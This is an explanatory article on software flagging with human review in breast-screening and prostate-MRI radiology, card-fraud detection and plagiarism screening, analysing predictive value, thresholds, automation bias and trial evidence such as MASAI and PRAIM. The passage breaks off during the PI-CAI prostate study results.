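# Machine flags and human review in radiology, payment-fraud detection and plagiarism screening

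## What is proposed, and what can a human check correct?

Machine flagging uses software to pick out the few cases that look suspicious from a large number. Hospitals use it on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and MRI scans, banks and card companies use it on payments, and universities and journals use it on essays and manuscripts that may contain copied or machine-written text. Missed cases and false alarms both do harm. When a case is missed, a tumour goes on growing, a thief empties an account, or a student gets away with a copied essay. A false alarm may put a healthy woman through weeks of worry and a biopsy, block an honest customer's card abroad, or lead to a cheating charge against a student who wrote her own essay.

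The proposal is much the same in all three fields. A model trained on labelled past cases gives each new scan, payment or text a score. A case that scores above a chosen threshold gets a flag, or alert. A person then decides what to do: call the patient back for more tests, block the card, open a misconduct inquiry, or let the matter drop. This last step, human review, is usually meant to keep the software's mistakes from affecting anyone. In their interdisciplinary framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that overseers can overlook wrong outputs, add errors of their own, and end up responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

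The best-known argument over whether to keep the human reviewer at all is about radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern image recognition, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that software would do better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, also recalls that he compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that software would take over the diagnostic reading of images from his advice about training. The prediction lay within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depends on what other work radiologists do, on regulators and on insurers.

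The profession replied that AI should assist radiologists. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, Langlotz (2019) wrote, in a line people still repeat, that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who also advises imaging-AI companies, pointed to how much the work covers. One catalogue of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations, whereas researchers typically test an algorithm on one disease or a handful. As Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, defenders of assistance also argue that a radiologist may correct a mistaken prediction and may know things about the patient, such as symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, that the software never received.

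Hinton has since moved towards this view. He told Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. This settles the argument about jobs so far, but it is weak evidence about accuracy, because demand for scans has also risen and the American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Langlotz cautions that American radiologists bought an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms in large numbers, helped by extra reimbursement, but later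 studies found no appreciable effect on their accuracy. He suspects that the many false alarms reduced their attention.

### How software arrives at a flag

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, here "suspicious" and "harmless". It starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, the program computes a score for a past case, compares it with the label people gave that case, and shifts the numbers slightly to bring the score closer to the label. It repeats this over thousands or millions of cases. The numbers come to reflect whatever regularities separate the two groups of labelled cases, without anyone writing down what a tumour or a fraud looks like. The chest X-ray model that Agarwal and colleagues used was trained this way on about 250,000 labelled images, and for a new image it gives a probability for each of several diseases. For payments, the Fraud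 Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a classifier whose features are the current transaction, the cardholder's average spending, the number of purchases that day, and the location of earlier purchases.

The score cannot be more reliable than the labels it is based on. In card fraud, many labels come from investigators, who phone the cardholder about an alert and then record the payment as genuine or fraudulent. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured both the software and their radiologists against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists, which they say is not literal ground truth. A reported result such as "catches 90% of cases" therefore depends on who decided which cases were real.

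Someone also has to choose the threshold. NPS's *The sensitivity and specificity of tests*, an Australian guide for clinicians, illustrates the trade-off with blood sugar as a test for diabetes. A cut-off of 5 mmol/L would catch 98% of diabetics but mislabel more than three-quarters of healthy people. A cut-off above 13 mmol/L would mislabel no healthy people but miss many diabetics. Classifier scores involve the same trade-off. A press release from the manufacturer Hologic describes mammography software that scores each suspicious lesion from 0 to 100 and combines these into a score for the whole exam. In a retrospective set of 7,500 exams with 600 cancers, a threshold of 65 marked 11.6% of the exams as high priority, and those exams held 41.5% of the cancers. Lower thresholds captured more cancers but also sent more exams to the front of the queue.

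Text matching, the older method of plagiarism screening, needs no training on labelled cases of misconduct. The software searches for runs of words that a submitted text shares with a store of web pages, publications and earlier student papers. It then produces a similarity report, which lists the matching passages with their sources and gives an overall percentage. The percentage measures overlap, not the probability that someone cheated, since a properly quoted passage matches its source as well as a plagiarised one does. A reader can compare each passage with the source shown next to it. An AI-writing detector, by contrast, is a classifier in the sense of the previous paragraphs. It estimates how likely it is that a language model produced the text, and has no source to show the reader.

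### Four outcomes, and why rarity matters

Every flagging decision ends in one of four ways. The software flags a real case (a true positive), flags a harmless one (a false positive, or false alarm), leaves a real case unflagged (a false negative, or miss), or leaves a harmless case unflagged (a true negative). Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the software flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real.

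None of these figures answers the question that faces a radiologist or fraud analyst with a flag on her screen, namely how likely this flag is to be right. The answer to that is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of flagged cases that are real. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula, which in the terms used here reads:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

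The numerator counts the real cases that are flagged, and the denominator adds the harmless cases that are flagged. When real cases are rare, there are so many harmless ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones.

Take an invented system that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and give it 100,000 cases. Only the base rate changes from row to row:

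| Base rate | Real cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms | All flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 0.6% | 600 | 540 | 994 | 1,534 | 35% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 91% |

In the top row, the false positive rate is 1%, yet eleven in twelve flags are wrong. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% false positive rate for a system whose flags are nearly all wrong.

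For the same reason, a PPV from one study does not carry over to another setting. Altman and Bland give the example of a liver scan whose abnormal results were correct 88% of the time in a group of patients three-quarters of whom had abnormal livers. If only a quarter had abnormal livers, the PPV would be 45% at the same sensitivity and specificity. In the Hologic sample, 8% of exams had cancer. About 249 of the 870 high-priority exams contained a cancer, if each cancer was in a separate exam, which gives a PPV of 29%. At a base rate of 0.6%, which is nearer to ordinary breast screening, the same threshold would give a PPV of less than 3%.

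A system with a low PPV can still be worth using. Agarwal and colleagues propose acting on a case when the odds that it is real exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a missed cancer is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary further test, it makes sense to act on any case with odds better than 1 to 20 (a probability of just under 5%), which includes even the flags in the top row. The result is different when acting on a flag means accusing someone of misconduct.

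### What the reviewer changes

Suppose a person then reviews the 1,089 flags in the top row, clearing 90% of the false alarms and confirming 95% of the real cases. About 100 of the 999 false alarms and, on average, 85.5 of the 90 real cases remain flagged. PPV rises from 8% to about 46%, a large improvement for people whom the software wrongly flagged. Sensitivity, however, falls from 90% to 85.5%, because she wrongly clears four or five real cases. She also never sees the ten real cases that the software did not flag.

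Both results follow from general rules. If a case counts as positive only when two tests in a row are positive, and the tests' errors are independent, the sensitivities multiply, as Ausvet's *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series* explains. Here, that gives 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The gain in PPV is easiest to follow in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is real by the likelihood ratio, which Altman and Bland define as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. For the software, this ratio is 0.90/0.01, or 90, which raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:11. The reviewer's confirmation multiplies the odds again, by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, making them slightly worse than even.

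A better reviewer would lose fewer real cases, but even with perfect judgement she would only raise PPV to 100%, while sensitivity would stay at 90%. Reviewing only flagged cases can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed cases. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the same problem in medical test sequences, in which a false negative on the first test prevents the second from being used, so the sequence performs badly even if the second test is excellent. Gaube and colleagues hold that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. This reviewer has neither for the ten unflagged cases.

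The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold so that more real cases reach the reviewer. Suppose the software then catches 97% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the reviewer's error rates stay the same, she and the software together catch 92% of real cases, slightly more than the software caught alone at the old threshold. But she has to read 5,092 flags instead of 1,089, and only about 16% of the cases she confirms are real. Another possibility is to have someone check a random sample of unflagged cases. This is a poor way to find misses at this base rate. At the old threshold, only ten of the 98,911 unflagged cases are real, so a sample of a thousand would contain about 0.1 real cases on average.

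The reviewer's figures of 90% and 95% also call for caution, because they are rates among flagged cases and shouldn't be taken from a test on ordinary ones. An analyst who clears nine in ten harmless payments picked at random may do much worse with the harmless payments that the software flagged, because those look like fraud. Fanshawe and colleagues call two tests related in this way conditionally dependent. When both tests must be positive, a tendency to err on the same healthy people lowers the combined specificity, though a tendency to agree on sick people means that fewer real cases are lost at the second step. The Fraud Detection Handbook notes that investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may ignore further ones when too many turn out to be false. A reviewer who clears 90% of false alarms at first may clear a smaller share after many flags.

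### Three places to put the person

The discussion so far assumes that a person sees only what the software flags. This is one of three common arrangements, which differ in which of the software's errors a person has a chance to correct.

In some systems, a person reads every case with the machine's marks beside her. Britain's National Health Service has begun a three-year trial of this kind, planned to include 700,000 women. According to Vidal's *Un vaste essai de dépistage du cancer du sein assisté par l'IA*, two specialists now examine each mammogram, and the trial will test whether one radiologist with AI can do as well. If the software misses a tumour, the radiologist may still see it. In Knowable Magazine, Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%, and argues that the radiologist will still find some of the remaining 5%. How many depends on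 how much the nodules she finds overlap with those the software finds. If the two err independently and a find by either counts, together they detect 99.5%. If she finds only nodules that the software also finds, the total stays at 95%.

The 99.5% figure counts every find by either reader, a rule Fanshawe and colleagues call "believe the positive". This rule normally adds up the false alarms of both. In practice a radiologist rejects some of the software's marks, which reduces false alarms but will sometimes discard a real nodule. The figure also depends on her examining an unmarked scan as carefully as she would without the software. Automation bias, the habit of giving too much weight to the machine's output, including the absence of a mark, would reduce the gain.

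Fraud investigators mostly read only what the scoring rules or the model have flagged, and some researchers would like to do the same in mammography. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. The researchers in that study suggest passing only scans with high AI scores to a radiologist. On those past scans, the rule would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what radiologists would do with the time saved. But the researchers could count the missed cancers only because radiologists had already read the scans. In live use, nobody would read the low-scoring scans, and doctors would find the missed cancers later, some of them as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening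 rounds.

The last option is to let the software settle the clear cases and give a person the uncertain ones. A payment system with two thresholds approves whatever scores below the lower one, declines whatever scores above the upper one, and sends the review band between them to an analyst. Such a rule is generally called deferral. It resembles what Fanshawe and colleagues call "believe the extreme", where only patients with an indeterminate first result go on to a second test. The scheme that Agarwal and colleagues study for X-rays can send a case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The person need not be an expert, since the Fraud Detection Handbook mentions recent systems that skip the investigators when a payment scores very high and send the cardholder a request to confirm it, for instance by text message.

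Deferral sends people the cases that the software scores as least certain, so it works only if the software's errors fall among those cases. A fraud that closely imitates the customer's habits scores low and goes through without an analyst seeing it. An honest but unusual purchase, such as a first large payment from a new country, may score high enough to be refused automatically, also without reaching an analyst.

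## Does AI-supported reading find more breast cancers in screening?

Researchers have tried such arrangements on hundreds of thousands of women in breast screening. European programmes mostly use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram separately. In Germany, if either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, give figures for 201,079 German women whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI. Out of every 1,000 women, about 109 had their mammograms referred to a conference. Doctors recalled 38, recommended a biopsy for 10 and found cancer in 6. Two human readers therefore also raise far more false alarms than true ones. In Europe, AI has to improve on two readers,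 which is harder than helping a radiologist who reads alone, as most American radiologists do.

### From four images to one score

A standard screening exam consists of four X-ray images, two views of each breast. Current software usually processes them with a convolutional neural network. The network's first layer slides filters, which are small grids of numbers adjusted during training, across the image and records where the local pattern of light and dark resembles each filter. A filter might match an edge or a bright speck. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger patterns, such as a cluster of specks or a dense mass with lines radiating from it.

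The German study used software from the company Vara that was trained on more than two million images. The labels came from radiologists' reports and biopsy results, and the developers used later screening rounds to confirm that the "normal" examples were normal. Radiologists also drew outlines on more than 200,000 images. Training on such outlines allows a network to mark where an abnormality lies as well as give a score. The software first scores each image. Another model then combines these scores, and any from the woman's earlier mammograms, into one number between 0 and 1 for the whole exam.

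Vara's product uses two versions of this process, one tuned for high sensitivity to tag exams as normal and one tuned for high specificity to produce alerts. The developers set the thresholds on past German exams so that about 60% of exams would be tagged as normal and 1.5% would trigger an alert. The remaining exams get no message.

Transpara, a rival product from ScreenPoint Medical, gives each exam a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious locations. The Swedish trial described below used this software.

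### An earlier generation that did not help

As *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* recounts, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998, and Medicare began paying for it in 2002. The approval was based on promising results from test sets of mammograms. The program marked possible abnormalities, and the radiologist decided whether any needed follow-up. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

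Results in ordinary clinics were disappointing. At seven American facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but radiologists still found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 exams. Sensitivity seemed to rise, from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer, too few to rule out chance.

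A later comparison covered about 496,000 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 that they read without it, between 2003 and 2009. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way, and sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. Among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.29 to 0.97) came close to including 1, which would mean no difference. Automation bias could explain this result if radiologists had come to treat unmarked areas as safe, but so could a difference between the two groups of women that the researchers could not measure.

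The marks were hard to use because cancer was rare among the women screened. The software made up to four marks per exam on average, or up to 4,000 per 1,000 women. Only four or five of those women had cancer, so radiologists had to dismiss nearly every mark they saw.

An English trial had a better result. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one radiologist using the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two radiologists without it found 199. The recall rate was 3.9% with the software and 3.4% without it. The trial did not test one radiologist without the software, so it cannot show how much the software's marks helped. The American figures suggest that they may have helped little. Either way, this history is a reason to ask for trials in working screening programmes before believing results from test sets. Newer software has now been tested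 in such a trial.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final analysis, which excludes 19 of these women.

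In the AI group, Transpara scored each exam. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that exams with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and exams with a score of 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, but most mammograms no longer had a second reader, which reduced the reading workload by 44%. If this figure counts individual readings, about one exam in eight must have gone to two radiologists.

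The researchers published their results in stages. Among the first 80,033 women, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both. With all the women included, the gap widened, and detection was 29% higher in the AI group. The main results follow, with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening* and detection rates from an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

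| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had higher sensitivity (p = 0.031) and no worse specificity. The advantage held across age groups and levels of breast density. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without it among women with extremely dense breasts, where tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray.

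In the trial, the software both sorted the exams and helped radiologists read them, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the software's marks and how much from knowing that an exam had scored 10.

### Are there really 12% fewer interval cancers?

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have made the woman ill, so finding more of them does not prove a benefit. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome, counting those diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and a programme that catches dangerous tumours earlier should leave fewer of them.

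The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. Many press reports treated this difference as an established reduction. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) said AI-assisted screening had "achieved a 12% reduction" in interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* went further, reporting a 12% lower rate of breast cancer diagnosis in the following years. The manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, put the 12% in the headline of its own account, *MASAI RCT*, and lower down called it a "noninferior reduction", which confuses the claim that the rate was no worse with the claim that it was lower.

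The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference of 11. If researchers repeated the trial many times with software that made no difference, the gap between the groups would still typically vary by about 13 in either direction (the square root of 82 + 93), so chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The published p-value of 0.41 likewise means that a gap at least this large would occur in about 41% of such trials.

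The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The whole interval would have to lie below 1 to support a claim of a reduction.

The trial did establish non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers had set the margin at 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to stay below 1.20, and it was just below, at 1.18. This result is useful for a health service short of radiologists, because it means that removing the second reader from most exams probably did not raise interval cancers by 20% or more. The European position paper correctly calls the 12% difference non-significant.

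Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds in the AI group: 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 larger ones against 48, and 43 against 59 that were not of the luminal A subtype, which usually has the best outlook. They present these counts as descriptive. The consistency is encouraging, but the three categories overlap heavily, and each difference on its own could be due to chance.

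The 12% is still the best single estimate from the trial. But if it is the true effect, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

Even a perfect reader could prevent only some interval cancers. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) re-examined the last screening mammograms of 429 women who later had an interval cancer. Two radiologists sorted the mammograms into those with a visible cancer that screening had missed, those with minimal signs and those with nothing to see. Software can hardly help with the last group. *Performance across different versions* reports that the Transpara version from the Swedish trial gave its top score to 45% of the Norwegian exams that preceded an interval cancer.

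### The German study

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. Every mammogram still had two readers. Each could use a viewer with Vara's AI software or an ordinary one, and an exam counted as AI-supported if at least one reader used the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079.

The software helped in two ways. It tagged some exams as normal, and radiologists saw this tag in their list of exams before they opened the images. It also gave an alert, which Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net, but only after the radiologist had read the exam without any marks. If she called the exam normal and the software's score was above the upper threshold, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she could change her assessment or keep it. The alert therefore could not influence her first look. The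 normal tag could, and the researchers acknowledge that it may lower recalls partly through automation bias.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

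How far this result can be trusted depends on the adjustment. The researchers did not assign exams at random, and during the study they learned that some radiologists chose their viewer after seeing the tag. These radiologists used the AI viewer for exams tagged normal, because it had a special list for reading them quickly, and then switched to the other viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images together for part of the study, and because consensus conferences went more smoothly when both readers had used the same viewer. This moved exams with a higher chance of cancer into the control group, so the researchers had to drop their original analysis plan.

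The PRAIM researchers instead estimated the chance that each exam would be read with AI, given who the readers were and whether it had the normal tag, and gave most weight to exams where that chance was close to 50%, because the two groups are most alike there. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a gain of about 8%, so more than half of the reported increase comes from the adjustment. This is less worrying because the known bias worked against the AI group, and the same analysis found almost no effect for a placebo intervention, as it should. Still, the method can only correct for differences that the researchers identified and measured. MASAI is the stronger evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers because it was randomised, and PRAIM adds support from a different country and product.

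### Who caught what the other missed

PRAIM also recorded disagreements between radiologists and the software. In the AI group, the software showed an alert for 2,233 exams after a radiologist had called them normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts and rejected the other 1,156. They also sent 8,032 exams to a consensus conference even though the software had tagged them normal.

| | Alerts that radiologists accepted | Tagged normal, sent to conference anyway |
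|---|---|---|
| Exams | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |

The software corrected the radiologists about ten times as often as they corrected it, with far fewer false alarms per correction. Of the 204 cancers found after its alerts, 142 were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues write that all 204 would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because an alert depended on one radiologist's verdict, and a second radiologist also read the exam and might have caught the cancer. But most of the 204 were probably additional, since they amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0.

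The figures suggest that radiologists are still needed. Of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, about 1,455 are in neither column of the table, because they were in exams that had no normal tag and no accepted alert. The alerts worked only because radiologists rejected more than half of them. Some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may have marked real cancers, which the researchers plan to check with two to three years of follow-up.

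The 20 cancers found among tagged exams are more troubling when compared with the control group. The software also scored the control group's exams, although nobody used the AI viewer to read them. Radiologists found 25 cancers in the 107,164 control exams that the software classed as normal, but only 20 in the 154,891 such exams in the AI group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, causing them to overlook about 16 cancers. They read tagged exams in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for exams without any message.

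Selection prevents a firm conclusion, because a radiologist's choice of viewer could affect which group an exam counted in. For example, a radiologist might open a tagged exam, notice something odd and switch to the ordinary viewer to enlarge the images. If the other reader was also using an ordinary viewer, a cancer in that exam would count for the control group. These counts also lack the weighting that the researchers applied to their main results. With only 45 cancers in total, the gap is about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

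The similar rates of consensus review and recall in the two groups also fit poorly with simple inattention. Radiologists sent about 5% of tagged exams to a consensus conference in both groups, and recalled 1.2% of the women with tagged exams in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group. The groups differed only later, at biopsy, with 82 biopsies in the AI group and 86 in the much smaller set of control exams. Either there were fewer cancers to find, or radiologists in the AI group chose the wrong tagged exams to examine further. Follow-up should help distinguish these explanations too, since overlooked cancers will tend to reappear as interval cancers.

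Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers in those exams and avoided 1,905 recalls. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they did in the study, but they might judge differently if they no longer saw the exams tagged normal, which made up 59% of the AI group.

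### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She still has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, and no test can show afterwards that the treatment was unnecessary. The worry is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts. Only some cases become invasive.

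In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that increase was DCIS. DCIS detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, the AI group found more slow-growing grade 1 cancers and somewhat fewer fast-growing grade 3 cancers. The grade 3 difference is barely statistically significant and is one of many comparisons in the study. Older computer-aided detection showed a similar pattern in American clinics, where DCIS detection rose from about 0.95 to 1.2 per 1,000 and invasive cancer detection did not rise.

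In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ. The European position paper reports that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and its panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is reasonable but not decisive, because such a tumour could be a dangerous one caught early or a harmless one that would have stayed small.

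Based on the trial's published rates, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had roughly 76 fewer interval cancers than the control group, but it had only eleven fewer. Most of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise the sensitivity figures just as dangerous ones do, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers.

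The next screening rounds can show whether AI is finding the same cancers earlier or adding overdiagnosis. If it is finding them earlier, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time; otherwise, overdiagnosis becomes more likely. MASAI covered only one round (AJMC, 2026), PRAIM's published results required only 200 days of follow-up, and neither study has shown whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

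### Other trials and the decisions of screening programmes

Each of the two studies tested one product, and their methods were very different. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI also took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A programme that used MASAI's rule with a third company's software would be relying on evidence about a different product.

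Other designs have also done well. In ScreenTrustCAD, a non-randomised Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another test by the same researchers, in which exams above a set score went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged them. Eisemann and colleagues cite another study of AI as an extra reader in which most of the additional cancers were aggressive, which slightly reduces the concern about overdiagnosis. Because so many different arrangements find more cancers, the result is less likely to be an accident of one trial, but the best arrangement is unknown because nobody has compared them directly.

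ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom. The British trial is EDITH, the trial of 700,000 women mentioned earlier. A staff shortage is a good reason to adopt a method that is no worse than double reading and needs far fewer readings, and non-inferiority is the result that MASAI supports best. It is a weaker reason in the United States, where most mammograms have only one reader and there is no second reading to save. The American trial PRISM matters because the software there has to make a single radiologist better, which computer-aided detection failed to do.

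The software also changes after programmes buy it. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM and replaced the underlying models three times. On the Norwegian mammograms, a newer version of one commercial model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update brought the software closer to the radiologists' judgement but did not help it pick up cancers they had missed.

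## What does AI add to the reading of MRI scans?

An MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) exam is a set of three-dimensional volumes, each a stack of slices, whereas a mammogram is a flat image. Each volume, called a sequence, shows a different physical property of the tissue. For the prostate, T2-weighted images show the anatomy, and diffusion-weighted images show how freely water moves. Water moves less freely where tumour cells are tightly packed, so a tumour tends to look bright on the diffusion images and dark on a map calculated from them. Because the volumes are three-dimensional, MRI software often uses filters shaped like small cubes instead of flat grids. It also compares the same spot across all the sequences, which works less well if the patient moved between sequences.

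Scanners also differ, and brightness in most MRI sequences has no standard unit, so the same prostate can look different on a scanner with a stronger magnet or one from another manufacturer. A model trained at one hospital may therefore do worse elsewhere. Early research rarely checked for this. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, by Giganti and colleagues, cites a review in which 14 of 17 studies used scans from a single site and a single manufacturer's scanners.

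Nearly everyone in breast screening is healthy, whereas most people have an MRI scan because something already seems wrong. For the prostate, the usual reasons are a raised blood level of the protein PSA or an abnormal physical examination. In most of the prostate studies below, between a quarter and a half of the men had clinically significant cancer, so a positive reading is much more likely to be right than in breast screening. In one of these studies, readers without AI had a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of about 47%. At that study's base rate of 34%, these figures give a PPV of 48%, compared with about 1% at the 0.6% base rate typical of breast screening.

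Researchers can assess whether software helps by testing the model alone on stored scans, comparing readers with and without it, or studying patients whose doctors use it. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, took the third approach. Research on MRI has mostly used the first two.

### The software alone on stored scans

An earlier systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer*, found too little evidence to support using such software in clinics, partly because most studies were small and were done at a single centre. In a much larger study, *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) trained and tuned a system on 9,207 Dutch exams and tested it on 1,000 others from the Netherlands and Norway. The system averages the output of five models. It marks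 suspected lesions, gives each a likelihood score, and uses the highest as the patient's score.

The target was clinically significant cancer, defined as Gleason grade group 2 or higher. The grade describes how abnormal the cancer looks under a microscope. Doctors often monitor group 1 cancers instead of treating them, so finding one may worry a man with little benefit to him. The researchers used tissue samples and at least three years of follow-up to determine who had significant cancer.

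A panel of 62 radiologists from 20 countries read 400 of the test exams. They used PI-RADS, a standard five-point scale of suspicion, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as positive.

The study's main measures included the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing systems because it does not depend on one threshold or on the base rate, but it does not show how many men at a hospital would have a needless biopsy.

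The software had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the radiologists. At the radiologists' average sensitivity of 89.4%, it would have raised half as many false alarms as they did, giving it a specificity of about 79% instead of their 57.7%.

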